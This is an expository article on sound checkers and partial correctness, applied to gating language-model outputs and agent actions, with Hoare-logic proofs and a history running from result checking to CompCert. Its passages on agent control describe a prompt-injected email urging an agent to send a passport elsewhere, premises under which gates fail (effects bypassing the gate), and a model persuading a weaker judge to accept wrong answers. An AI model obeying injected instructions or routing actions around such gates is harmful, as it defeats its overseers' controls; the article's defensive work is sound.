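# Checking every AI output instead of guaranteeing completion: partial correctness with sound checkers

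## Background: partial correctness, safety properties and sound checkers

A language model is a program that returns text, and nobody can prove in advance that the text will be correct. But an ordinary program around the model can release only outputs that a trusted checker has accepted. This restriction holds whatever the model does, though whether the program releases any output depends on how capable the model is.

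Kleppmann (2025) makes this argument for formal proofs written by a model in *Prediction*, a blog post about formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets a stated requirement). Kleppmann writes that it does not matter if the model produces nonsense, because a proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force another attempt.

We can prove that no bad output gets out, but for present models we can only measure whether a good output eventually does. Computer scientists made the same distinction for ordinary programs decades before language models existed, and their terms apply here almost unchanged.

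### Partial and total correctness

Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace this line of work back to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing asked how one could check a routine in the sense of "making sure that it is right". He proposed that the programmer write down assertions about the values in the machine, so that someone else could check each one. Separately, the checker has to verify that the process ends.

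Twenty years later Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned the first part into a logic. Its basic formula is the Hoare triple, which people now write as

{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program, P (the precondition) is a statement about the variables before C runs, and Q (the postcondition) is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q is true when C finishes. Q serves as the specification, the formal statement of what an output must satisfy.

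The words "when C finishes" are important. Hoare's example uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the numbers are non-negative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

For x = 7 and y = 2, r runs through 7, 5, 3 and 1 while q counts up from 0, so the program correctly ends with quotient 3 and remainder 1. Hoare proved that the program satisfies the postcondition x = r + y·q and r < y, with no precondition. The proof uses the loop invariant x = r + y·q, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. It holds at the start because r equals x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y·q does not change. The loop can stop only when y ≤ r is false, which gives the other half of the postcondition, r < y.

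If y = 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the condition 0 ≤ r stays true and the program runs forever. The triple is still true because it only concerns runs that finish, and no run that finishes gives a wrong answer.

Apt and Olderog define a program as *partially correct* if every terminating computation that starts in a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q. It is *totally correct* if every computation that starts in a state satisfying P terminates in a state satisfying Q. The division program is partially correct for all inputs, but totally correct only if the precondition includes y > 0. Proving total correctness also requires finding a quantity, in this program r, that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever.

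A program that loops forever is partially correct for every specification, because it never finishes with a wrong result. Hoare acknowledged that the rules "give no basis for a proof" of termination, and that a run may also fail because it runs out of memory or hits a time limit. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, Hoare thought it probably better to prove only that the result is correct if the program finishes, and to rely on the machine to warn when it had to abandon a run. A system that checks every model output can follow roughly the same design by abstaining, which means stopping and reporting that it has no accepted output.

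### Safety and liveness

Partial correctness suits a program that takes an input, computes and stops. Many programs are not supposed to stop, and Lamport (1977) introduced a more general pair of terms for these in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as two processes writing to the same file at once. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as every request eventually getting a reply. Lamport gives partial correctness as an example of a safety property and termination as an example of a liveness property.

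These descriptions were informal. As Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls, a rigorous definition of safety followed in 1984 and one of liveness in 1985. The second came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who set out both definitions side by side. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops just repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Then:

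- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that lies in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in a run, and nothing afterwards can repair it. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because the required event might still happen later.

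"Never release a wrong answer" is a safety property on this definition. If a system breaks the rule, it does so at the moment it releases the wrong answer, and nothing it does later can undo that. "Eventually release an answer" is a liveness property. Even after ten thousand rejected candidates, the next one could still pass, so no finite log can show a violation. Adding a deadline changes this. "Release an answer within an hour" is a safety property, because a log of the first hour is enough to show a violation.

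Total correctness combines a safety property (partial correctness) with a liveness property (termination). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits this way. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. The runs that S and L have in common are exactly the runs in P. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. Then all its continuations would lie in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the definition of S.

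Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs, and this matters more in practice than their definitions do. A safety proof uses an invariant, as in the division example. A program around a language model can maintain an invariant without relying on the model. For example, "everything released so far has passed the checker" stays true as long as the program releases only outputs that pass. A liveness proof needs the quantity that keeps decreasing. For a loop that repeatedly requests candidates from a model, that quantity would have to measure how far the model still is from an acceptable answer, and nobody has such a measure.

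### Sound and complete checkers

A checker either accepts or rejects a candidate output. The output either satisfies the specification or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output satisfies the specification** | A good output gets out | A good output is lost. A *complete* checker never does this |
| **Output does not satisfy it** | False acceptance. A *sound* checker never does this | The gate blocks a bad output |

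A checker is sound if accept(y) implies Q(y) for every output y, and complete if Q(y) implies accept(y) for every output y. The gate in the table is the part of the system that every output must pass.

The safety half of the argument needs the checker to be sound but not complete, so even a checker that rejects everything is good enough, because it never wrongly accepts an output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make the same observation about guards on language models: a guard that blocks everything is sound, and one that lets everything through is "permissive", their word for complete. They prove that if the model can produce any string, a computable guard can be both sound and permissive exactly when some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, every sound guard blocks infinitely many outputs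 that the policy permits.

The word "sound" can seem to change its meaning from one source to the next. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, explains why in lecture slides. An analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true, so what soundness means in practice depends on the kind of claim. For a tool that reports bugs, soundness means that every reported bug is real. A type checker claims that the programs it accepts are free of certain errors, so it is sound if it misses none of those errors in them. The checkers relevant here all make the second kind of claim, namely that an output satisfies the specification.

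### The model as an arbitrary function

Proving something about a program requires knowing something about the parts it calls. A Hoare triple is enough for an ordinary subroutine, but there is no usable triple for a language model. The model computes its replies from a very large number of learned weights, and nobody has proved, for any postcondition a user would care about, that the reply to every prompt satisfies it.

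*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) reviews other sources of confidence in a model. Alignment training, interpretability and monitoring of a model's written reasoning each depend on some property of learned behaviour that no one can formally verify, and experiments have caught several of these properties failing. For example, the paper cites "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that survived standard safety training. Some recent methods rigorously bound how often a model breaks a rule, but such a bound holds for a specified distribution of inputs, and an attacker can use inputs that don't follow that distribution.

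The proof makes no assumptions about the model's output, so the model may return any string at any call. Verification languages have long had a device for this, called "havoc". Moon and Varshney use it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They declare the model as a method with no body, so the verifier must allow for every value of the method's return type. In their case, the type is a fixed menu of actions open to an AI agent. They prove that the surrounding software, a small agent framework called PocketFlow, obeys its policy whichever action the model returns. Where the model returns free text, the type is the set of all strings.

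Treating the model as arbitrary assumes less than treating it as random, because the proof can't rely on the probabilities of different outputs. It must hold even if the model returns the most damaging string available every time. Such a proof covers a model that hallucinates, has been sabotaged, or is controlled by malicious text in its prompt. It also applies to future models without being redone.

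For an arbitrary model, a guarantee of completion (the release of an accepted output for the task) is false. The assumption allows a model that returns the empty string at every call. A system that gets all its candidates from this model and checks them with a sound checker will never release anything for a task that the empty string does not solve, however the surrounding program is written. Guaranteeing completion therefore requires bringing back an assumption about the model.

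### The trusted base

A guarantee that holds for any model depends on other software, hardware and assumptions being right. Together, these make up the trusted base. The idea comes from computer security. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without doing harm.

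In an example from Lampson and colleagues, a system may have to search databases and contact distant servers for evidence to decide whether a user may open a file. A very simple algorithm can then check that the evidence justifies access. Only this algorithm and the relevant encryption have to be trustworthy, not the machinery that gathered the evidence. They add that if the untrusted parts fail, the system may deny access it should have granted, but it will not grant access it should have denied. A language model that proposes answers is in the same position as the evidence-gathering machinery, and the same qualification applies to it.

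The size of the trusted base varies, and careful projects document what is in it. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version), about 1,200 lines of startup code, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. The compiler used to be on the list too, but on some processors it no longer is, because an automatic tool now verifies its output. Other assumptions will always remain, because no proof about the code can rule out a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

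Moon and Varshney give the corresponding list for their agent framework. It includes the Dafny verifier and compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every real effect of the agent passes through the interface they modelled. It also includes the policy, which is easy to overlook, but excludes the model, its prompts and its training. A checker that enforces the wrong specification will let through outputs that nobody wanted, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty of verification to shift to writing the correct specification as proofs become easier to produce.

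*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified checkers for solvers, so that nobody has to trust the solvers themselves. An appendix lists everything that the result still relies on. The list includes the compilers and the proof-checking kernel, along with more mundane items such as the parsers that read the problem in and the few lines of code that turn the checker's result into a printed verdict.

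## The generate-and-check loop and the proof that it never releases a bad output

The simplest system that checks every output is a generate-and-check loop:

```
repeat
    x := any string        (the model's reply)
until check(x)
release x
```

The program requests a candidate from the model and runs the checker on it. The candidate can be any string, so the request is modeled by the havoc assignment described above. If the checker rejects the candidate, the program requests another. If the checker accepts it, the program releases that candidate and stops.

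Factoring is a convenient example because checking an answer takes one multiplication. Suppose the task is to split 8051 into two factors. The specification requires x to be a pair of whole numbers (a, b) with a·b = 8051, a > 1 and b > 1. The checker reads the string as a pair of numbers, multiplies them and tests these conditions. It rejects any string it cannot read as a pair.

| Call | Model's candidate | What the checker finds | Verdict |
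|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 8051) | The product is 8051, but one factor is 1 | Reject |
| 2 | (7, 1150) | The product is 8050 | Reject |
| 3 | (83, 97) | The product is 8051 and both factors exceed 1 | Accept |

The program releases only (83, 97). The model may have found this pair by noticing that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or it may have guessed. The check works equally well either way. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the same point about code and mathematical proofs, whose proposer may have learned something or may just be a lucky guesser.

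Working systems usually tell the model why its last attempt failed. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) presents such a loop for SysMLv2, a language for describing engineered systems. A commercial-grade checker examines each candidate, the program passes any error messages back to the model, and the run ends only when the checker reports zero errors. Feedback can improve the next candidate, so it affects how soon the loop ends. It doesn't affect the safety proof, which already assumes that the model may return any string.

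### The proof in Hoare's logic

Hoare's rules apply to while loops, so we first rewrite the program in that form:

```
x := any string
while not check(x) do
    x := any string
release x
```

The proof uses three rules from Hoare:

- Composition: if {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.
- Iteration: if {P and B} C {P}, then {P} while B do C {P and not B}.
- Consequence: a triple stays true if we strengthen its precondition or weaken its postcondition.

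We also need a rule for "x := any string". Q is guaranteed to hold after this assignment only if Q holds for every string x. With this rule, the proof is six lines long.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {true} x := any string {true} | "True" holds whatever x is |
| 2 | {not check(x)} x := any string {true} | Consequence, from line 1 |
| 3 | {true} while not check(x) do x := any string {check(x)} | Iteration, from line 2 |
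| 4 | {true} x := any string; while not check(x) do x := any string {check(x)} | Composition, from lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | check(x) implies spec(x) | The checker is sound |
| 6 | {true} x := any string; while not check(x) do x := any string {spec(x)} | Consequence, from lines 4 and 5 |

By line 6, if the loop finishes, x satisfies the specification. The program releases x immediately afterwards, so it never releases a bad output.

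The loop invariant is "true", a statement that holds in every state. The division program needed the invariant x = r + y·q to carry information from one pass to the next, and finding it was the hard part of the proof. This loop doesn't need a stronger invariant because the exit condition supplies all the information the proof needs. The proof treats the model's reply as "any string", so the same six lines apply to every model.

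We can also show this without Hoare's rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) treats all the outside responses a program receives, including model outputs, as one arbitrary sequence called an oracle trace. If we fix such a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the loop becomes a deterministic program. It releases the first xᵢ that the checker accepts, or runs forever if the checker accepts none. Neither case releases a rejected string, and because the sequence was arbitrary, this holds for every sequence.

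Hoare's rules assume that evaluating a condition has no side effects, so the checker must not alter x, and the program must release exactly the string it checked. This takes some care when several processes run at once. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate called the Airlock, which performs an AI agent's action only if the agent supplies a valid proof that the action respects an agreed contract. The Airlock discards its verdict whenever a new request replaces the old one, and each accepted proof authorises a single action with exactly the inputs that the proof covers. Without these restrictions, an agent could get a harmless request approved and then swap in another.

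### A task with no solution

If the number is instead 8053, which is prime, no pair satisfies the specification, so the checker rejects every string. The model might output (1, 8053), (83, 97) again, or the statement that 8053 is prime. That statement is true, but the checker rejects it because it isn't a pair of factors. The loop never ends, so the program never releases anything wrong. Line 6 remains true for the same reason that the division program was partially correct for y = 0.

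The loop can run forever even when the task has a solution. For example, 8051 has nontrivial factors, but the loop would never stop if the model always answered (1, 8051). Someone reading the log could not tell whether the task has no solution or the model keeps failing to find one.

A wider specification that accepts either a pair of factors or a certificate that the number is prime gives every task an acceptable answer, though the model still has to find it. For 8053, the certificate could list the remainders, all nonzero, from dividing by each of the 24 primes up to 89. No larger primes are needed because the next one is 97, and 97² is more than 8053. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) describes similar checkers for logical formulas, which can verify either a solution or a proof that none exists.

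### The same result with Dijkstra's predicate transformers

A Hoare triple of this kind cannot distinguish 8051 from 8053, because it does not require the program to finish. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced a stronger notion, the weakest precondition wp(S, R). This is the condition a starting state must meet to guarantee that program S finishes in a state satisfying R. The weakest *liberal* precondition, wlp(S, R), also permits S to run forever. Both are called predicate transformers because they turn a condition on the final state into a condition on the starting state.

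Let LOOP be the program up to the release. Then

wlp(LOOP, spec(x)) = true.

From every starting state, LOOP either runs forever or finishes with an x that satisfies the specification. This restates line 6.

wp depends on how we treat the choice of x. Dijkstra's rule for a program that may take several branches requires every eligible branch to lead to an acceptable result. Computer scientists call this "demonic" choice, as though an opponent were choosing. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for exchanging verification tasks, specifies that verifiers should treat all choice, including havoc, this way.

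Dijkstra computes wp for a loop in stages. Let Hₖ be the condition under which the while loop is guaranteed to finish correctly after at most k passes. With no passes, x must already satisfy both check(x) and spec(x), which by soundness is the same as check(x):

H₀ = check(x)

If one pass is allowed, either x is acceptable already or every string that the model could return must be acceptable:

H₁ = check(x), or check(y) for every string y

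Any useful checker rejects at least one string, so the second alternative is false and H₁ equals H₀. The same calculation gives H₂, H₃ and so on. Extra passes never help, because the model can return a rejected string on each of them. The while loop is therefore guaranteed to finish only if x is acceptable before it begins. But the first line of LOOP also sets x to an arbitrary string, so every string would have to be acceptable. Hence

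wp(LOOP, spec(x)) = false.

No starting state guarantees that the loop will release an answer.

The opposite reading, "angelic" choice, assumes that whoever chooses x is trying to help. *Angelic Processes* (2015) explains that the definition replaces "for every" with "there exists". Likewise, the Hoare rules in *Verifying Programs with Logic and Extended Proof Rules* (2023) require a proof for both commands in a demonic choice but for only one in an angelic choice. In our calculation, H₁ and the weakest precondition of LOOP both become "check(y) for some string y", which is a statement about whether the task has an acceptable answer.

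| Condition | Who chooses x | Must the loop finish? | In general | For 8051 | For 8053 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wlp | An opponent | No | True | True | True |
| wp | An opponent | Yes | False | False | False |
| wp, angelic | A helper | Yes | Some string passes the check | True | False |

An incomplete checker can reject an output that satisfies the specification, so even a perfect helper may be unable to end the loop on a task that has an answer.

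Angelic choice does not fit into Dijkstra's original calculus, which has a law that if S can guarantee P and can guarantee Q, it can guarantee both together. A helper can make x equal (83, 97) or (97, 83), but not both at once. *Angelic Processes* recounts how Back and von Wright gave up this law so that one calculus could contain both kinds of choice.

Another of Dijkstra's laws, the Law of the Excluded Miracle, is that wp(S, false) = false, which means no program can be guaranteed to finish in a state that satisfies an impossible condition. The liberal version doesn't obey this law. For 8053, wlp(LOOP, false) = true, because the loop never finishes. A proof of partial correctness can therefore succeed for a specification that nothing could satisfy, without revealing that the specification is impossible.

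An actual model is neither an opponent nor a perfect helper. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) extends both readings to programs with random behaviour, where demonic choice gives the lowest expected outcome and angelic choice the highest. For 8051, the probability of a release is 0 under demonic choice and 1 under angelic choice, so narrowing the range requires information about the model. For 8053, the probability is 0 under either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) includes a similar asymmetry in its description of a model that writes proofs for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. The model has some unknown probability of proving a true statement but zero probability of proving a false one, because Rocq would reject the attempt.

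### What "unconditionally" means

The proof that the loop never releases a bad output makes no assumption about the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a similar theorem for AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. A monitor blocks any action outside the limits that the operator has set. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's behaviour, so it holds even for an agent that only pretends to be aligned.

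The main theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues covers every possible sequence of requests and proposed proofs. Because an agent acts repeatedly, "true" is no longer a strong enough invariant, so they use "the contract's constraints hold now". For each action, the agent must prove that the constraints will still hold however the outside world responds. This condition is a weakest precondition in which an opponent chooses the response.

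In the paper's example, an agent books a family's trip under a contract that lets it send their passport only to the consulate. An email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the agent tries to obey. The Airlock rejects the request without needing to recognise the email as an attack, because the agent cannot prove that this recipient is allowed.

These theorems replace trust in the model with trust in a few premises about the surrounding system, which people can examine and sometimes prove. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which tests the controls in agent software, considers the complaint that such a result is close to circular because it merely shows that a gate enforcing certain rules enforces those rules. The complaint has some merit, since a six-line proof whose invariant is "true" can't contain much mathematics.

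The argument also applies only where a suitable checker exists. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) call generate-and-check the dominant way of using language models in program analysis and verification, but note that many questions about software have no formal check. For example, whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects a particular system may depend on security advisories and informal documentation. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* notes a similar limit in learning from data, where no calculation can confirm that an estimated probability is the true one, because the world determines the true value.

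### The four premises

For the loop to be safe and worth using, four things must be true:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The specification expresses what the user wanted.
3. Every effect passes through the gate.
4. Producing nothing is acceptable.

Line 5 of the proof depends on soundness. If the checker wrongly accepts even one string, the guarantee fails, because the model may return any string, including that one on the first call. A low average error rate is not enough, and repetition makes the problem worse because the loop continues until the checker accepts something.

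*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports how often a language model used as a checker accepted wrong answers. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 of 198, or 9.1%, when the larger model was also told that its judge was smaller and instructed to keep its defence convincing. If each new wrong answer had an independent 9.1% chance of acceptance, a loop given only wrong answers would have a more than 99% chance of releasing one within 50 attempts.

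Some randomized checkers come much closer to soundness. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes six families of checking procedures that each accept a false claim with probability below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million, even when the prover is adversarial. With fresh randomness on each attempt, the chance of a false acceptance in a thousand attempts is below one in 8,000. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem for a sound checker, but it still requires no trust in the model.

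The specification matters because the proof establishes only spec(x). If the factoring specification had left out "greater than 1", the program would have released (1, 8051) on the first call, and all six lines of the proof would still have been correct. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about agents that delete files. A machine can fully check a proof that a file belongs to the user, lies in a permitted folder and is more than 30 days old, but it cannot check that these are the right conditions for deleting the file.

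When the output is an action, the system's records must also match the world. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment that the system records as within budget, even though the payment service charged an extra fee.

Line 1 implicitly requires every effect to pass through the gate, because the statement "x := any string" changes x and nothing else. A model that can send an email while composing its reply changes more than x, and the email may do harm even if the program never releases the reply. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), the only fact a verifier needs about the model is that the surrounding software can intercept each of its tool calls before the call takes effect.

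Ciliberto and colleagues prevent an agent from making payments that bypass the Airlock by running it in an isolated environment and keeping the payment credentials out of its reach. A more pessimistic formal description of what the agent might do would not be enough. If the description leaves those payments out, the theorem doesn't apply to the real system. If it includes them, and they could break the budget at any moment, no request can be proved safe and the Airlock rejects everything. *Stop Means Stop* similarly runs each of five agent frameworks in a restricted network where the gate is the only way out, and the operating system blocks any direct connection to the outside.

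The gate must also have enough information about each action to check it. In an example from David and colleagues, a contract allows an agent to read web pages but not to submit data to them. A monitor in the operating system can detect which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading or submitting data. The check must therefore happen before the request is encrypted.

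An unchecked output can also reach the user when the model writes text after the check. *Analyzing the Narration Gap* describes loops in which a solver produces a verified verdict and a language model then explains it to the user. The verdict is correct, but nothing has checked the explanation, which may state a different conclusion.

The proof holds even if producing nothing is unacceptable, but the guarantee may then be of little use, since wp(LOOP, spec(x)) is false. In mathematics, producing nothing is usually acceptable. According to *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), most hallucinations in its system should lead to no proof rather than a wrong one, which wastes time but misleads nobody. Software that uses the result still has to handle the case where there is none. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a call to an agent returns either a program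 that has passed the type checker or a special value, Nothing, so the call's declared type includes the possibility of failure.

Waiting can be harmful. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that manages cloud computing jobs on a fixed budget. The bill keeps rising while the Airlock rejects request after request, so the system needs a trusted fallback that can stop the jobs without the agent's help. The contract must also reserve enough money to pay for the time the shutdown takes.

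## Systems built on this division, from result checking to language models

Programmers checked the output of programs they did not trust long before language models existed. The untrusted program might be a faulty graph algorithm, an expert system, machine code from an unknown source or an optimising compiler. These systems differ mainly in how much the untrusted program does to make its answer easy to check.

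### Result checking

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed checking each result of a program instead of proving the whole program correct. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute some function and that halts on every input. A checker receives an input x and a number k, and it may also run P on other inputs. It must meet two conditions:

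- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

The second condition is soundness with a small chance of error. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, either verdict is acceptable.

Kompella and Adleman want the checker to be much faster than any program that solves the problem, or at least faster than the best known one. Otherwise, a checker could meet the definition by running a second, correct program and comparing the answers, which would make P unnecessary. Their checker for modular exponentiation, the computation of aᵇ mod m that underlies RSA encryption, uses the identity aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ.

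Suppose P returns 4 for 3⁵ mod 7, where the right answer is 5. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs P on 3² and 3⁷. P correctly returns 2 and 3. But 4 × 2 is 8, which is 1 mod 7 rather than 3, so the identity fails and the checker catches the error.

A program that always returned 1 would pass this test, because 1 × 1 = 1. The checker therefore begins with simple cases such as a¹ = a and works up to larger exponents, until it is very likely that P is right for most of them. The number of multiplications needed is proportional to log b for the fastest known method of computing aᵇ and to log log b for the checker. For an exponent with 2,048 binary digits, these logarithms are about 2,048 and 11.

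This kind of checker relies on P being a fixed function that always halts. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so comparing its replies to related questions proves much less.

### Certifying algorithms

A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and it is planar if it can be drawn without any edges crossing. In 1991 LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms, added a planarity test that implemented an algorithm already known to be correct. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, two of LEDA's developers, a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The two developers took several days to find the bug.

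McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) tell this story in *Certifying Algorithms* to explain why a program should justify its answers. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, which is evidence that a simple checker can use to confirm that the answer is correct.

Their first example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that we can colour each vertex red or green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. A certifying program also proves its answer, giving such a colouring for a "yes" and an odd cycle, a closed path with an odd number of edges, for a "no". Colours must alternate around any cycle, so on an odd cycle the first vertex would need both colours.

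The algorithm colours one vertex red, colours its neighbours green, colours their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. For every vertex after the first, it also records which neighbour that vertex was coloured from. In a square with corners a, b, c and d, the algorithm starts at a and colours a red, b and d green, and c red. Every side joins a red corner to a green one, so the algorithm returns this colouring.

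If we add the diagonal from a to c, b, c and d are all neighbours of a, so all three become green. The edge from b to c now joins two green vertices. Both got their colour from a, so the algorithm follows the records back to a and returns the cycle a, b, c, which has three edges. The checker confirms that these edges are in the graph and that their number is odd.

The checker's soundness depends only on the easy fact that a graph with an odd cycle is not bipartite. The algorithm can always find a witness because the converse also holds and every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, but a user doesn't need to know this to trust every accepted answer.

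A witness can also prove that a solution is the best possible. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. If some set of k vertices touches every edge in the graph, no matching can have more than k edges, because each edge in the matching contains a different vertex from the set. If a matching has k edges, such a set therefore proves that no larger matching exists.

Checkers are usually much shorter than the programs they check. LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. For maximum matchings the numbers are 280 and 26. McConnell and colleagues suggest that checkers this short are simple enough for any programmer to get right, though they also recommend formal verification where it is feasible. Formal verification is safer, since *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) applied formal methods to several of LEDA's checkers and found an error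 in one case study.

A checker can also be too simple. One that confirms only that a sorting program's output is in order would accept an empty list. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same elements as the input, and it needs a copy of the input that the sorting program cannot alter.

McConnell and colleagues distinguish algorithms that always halt from "weakly certifying" ones, which need to halt only on inputs that satisfy the precondition. Their example is a program that tries random values until some make a logical formula true, then returns those values as the witness. If no values work, it runs forever. This is the generate-and-check loop with random guesses in place of a language model's replies.

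### A verified checker for an expert system

Bartsch and Goerigk (2001), in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, applied the argument to an AI program called the Relais Master, an expert system that generated test plans for the relay circuits that control German railways. A plan lists electrical measurements for a robot to make. If the plan misses a defect, a faulty circuit could go back into service. The program relied on heuristics that were too complicated to verify.

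Bartsch and Goerigk left the expert system unchanged and wrote a separate checker. For each measurement in a plan, the checker works out what a successful result would prove. If current flows between two terminals, at least one path between them conducts. If no current flows, every path between them is broken somewhere. The checker accepts the plan only if these facts together prove that every component works, including that each relay contact conducts when closed and isolates when open.

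They proved with ACL2, an automated theorem prover, that any plan the checker accepts will detect every defect of this kind. They call this a partial correctness requirement and say they did not want to prove that the tool never fails. The checker may also reject a good plan.

A good plan should also switch the relays as few times as possible, because switching wears them out, but the checker does not check this. Bartsch and Goerigk explicitly separate the two requirements and claim a guarantee only for the one that affects safety.

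### Proof-carrying code

Machine code from an outside producer can harm the operating-system kernel that runs it, for instance by overwriting the kernel's memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee required the producer to supply a proof that the code is safe along with the code. A digital signature would only identify the producer, and even a trusted producer can make mistakes.

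The kernel publishes a safety policy. The producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together. The kernel then works out from the code and the policy which statement needs proving, and checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the code can run at full speed with no further checks.

The producer does the difficult work of finding the proof, and the kernel only has to check it. The kernel's owner does not have to trust the producer, the compiler or the tool that found the proof. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the kernel rejects the package unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code is safe too.

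The trusted base contains the policy, the proof checker and the component that turns the code into a statement to prove. That component must correctly describe what every machine instruction does. A later design moved this description into the safety policy, which made the trusted base simpler but the proofs more complicated.

The guarantee covers only the policy. A program that obeys every rule about memory may still compute the wrong answer.

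### Translation validation and CompCert

An optimising compiler rearranges a program heavily while translating it into machine code, and a mistake can introduce a bug that isn't in the source. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate program, the validator, checks after each compilation that the generated code behaves like the source.

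CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began developing in the mid-2000s, combines validation with direct proofs about the compiler. Its main theorem, which its developers proved in Rocq, has roughly this form for a source program S whose behaviour is well defined:

if compile(S) = OK(C), then the machine code C behaves as S prescribes.

The compiler may instead return an error, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. The proof has to rule out a compiler that silently produces wrong code, while he treats success on the programs people actually want to compile as a matter of quality, to be assessed by testing.

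Some of CompCert's passes combine an unverified search with a verified check. Register allocation, for example, assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables in use at the same time generally cannot share a register. If we draw a graph with an edge between each such pair and treat the registers as colours, the task resembles the bipartite test with more than two colours.

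Finding a good graph colouring is hard. In early versions of CompCert, unverified code searched for one using heuristics, and a verified check then tested whether any edge joined two vertices of the same colour. If the check failed, compilation stopped with an error. Because the check was verified, the developers did not have to prove anything about the heuristics.

Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy used the same approach for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. They proved that their validators accept only translations that preserve the program's behaviour. A validator may reject a correct translation, but by Leroy's reasoning that does not make the compiler incorrect. If the compiler can fall back on the code from before that pass, the user loses only the optimisation. Otherwise, compilation fails.

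### LLM-Modulo

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the unverified search. They argued that the models of the time could not plan reliably but were good at suggesting plans. In their design, called LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and a set of "critics" examines it. Hard critics check correctness, while soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models. The system can release a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

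Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the system's soundness to the critics and its completeness to the model's ability to generate all the relevant candidates. Completeness here means that the whole system finds a solution whenever one exists, so it also depends on the critics. A critic that rejects good plans can prevent the system from returning a solution.

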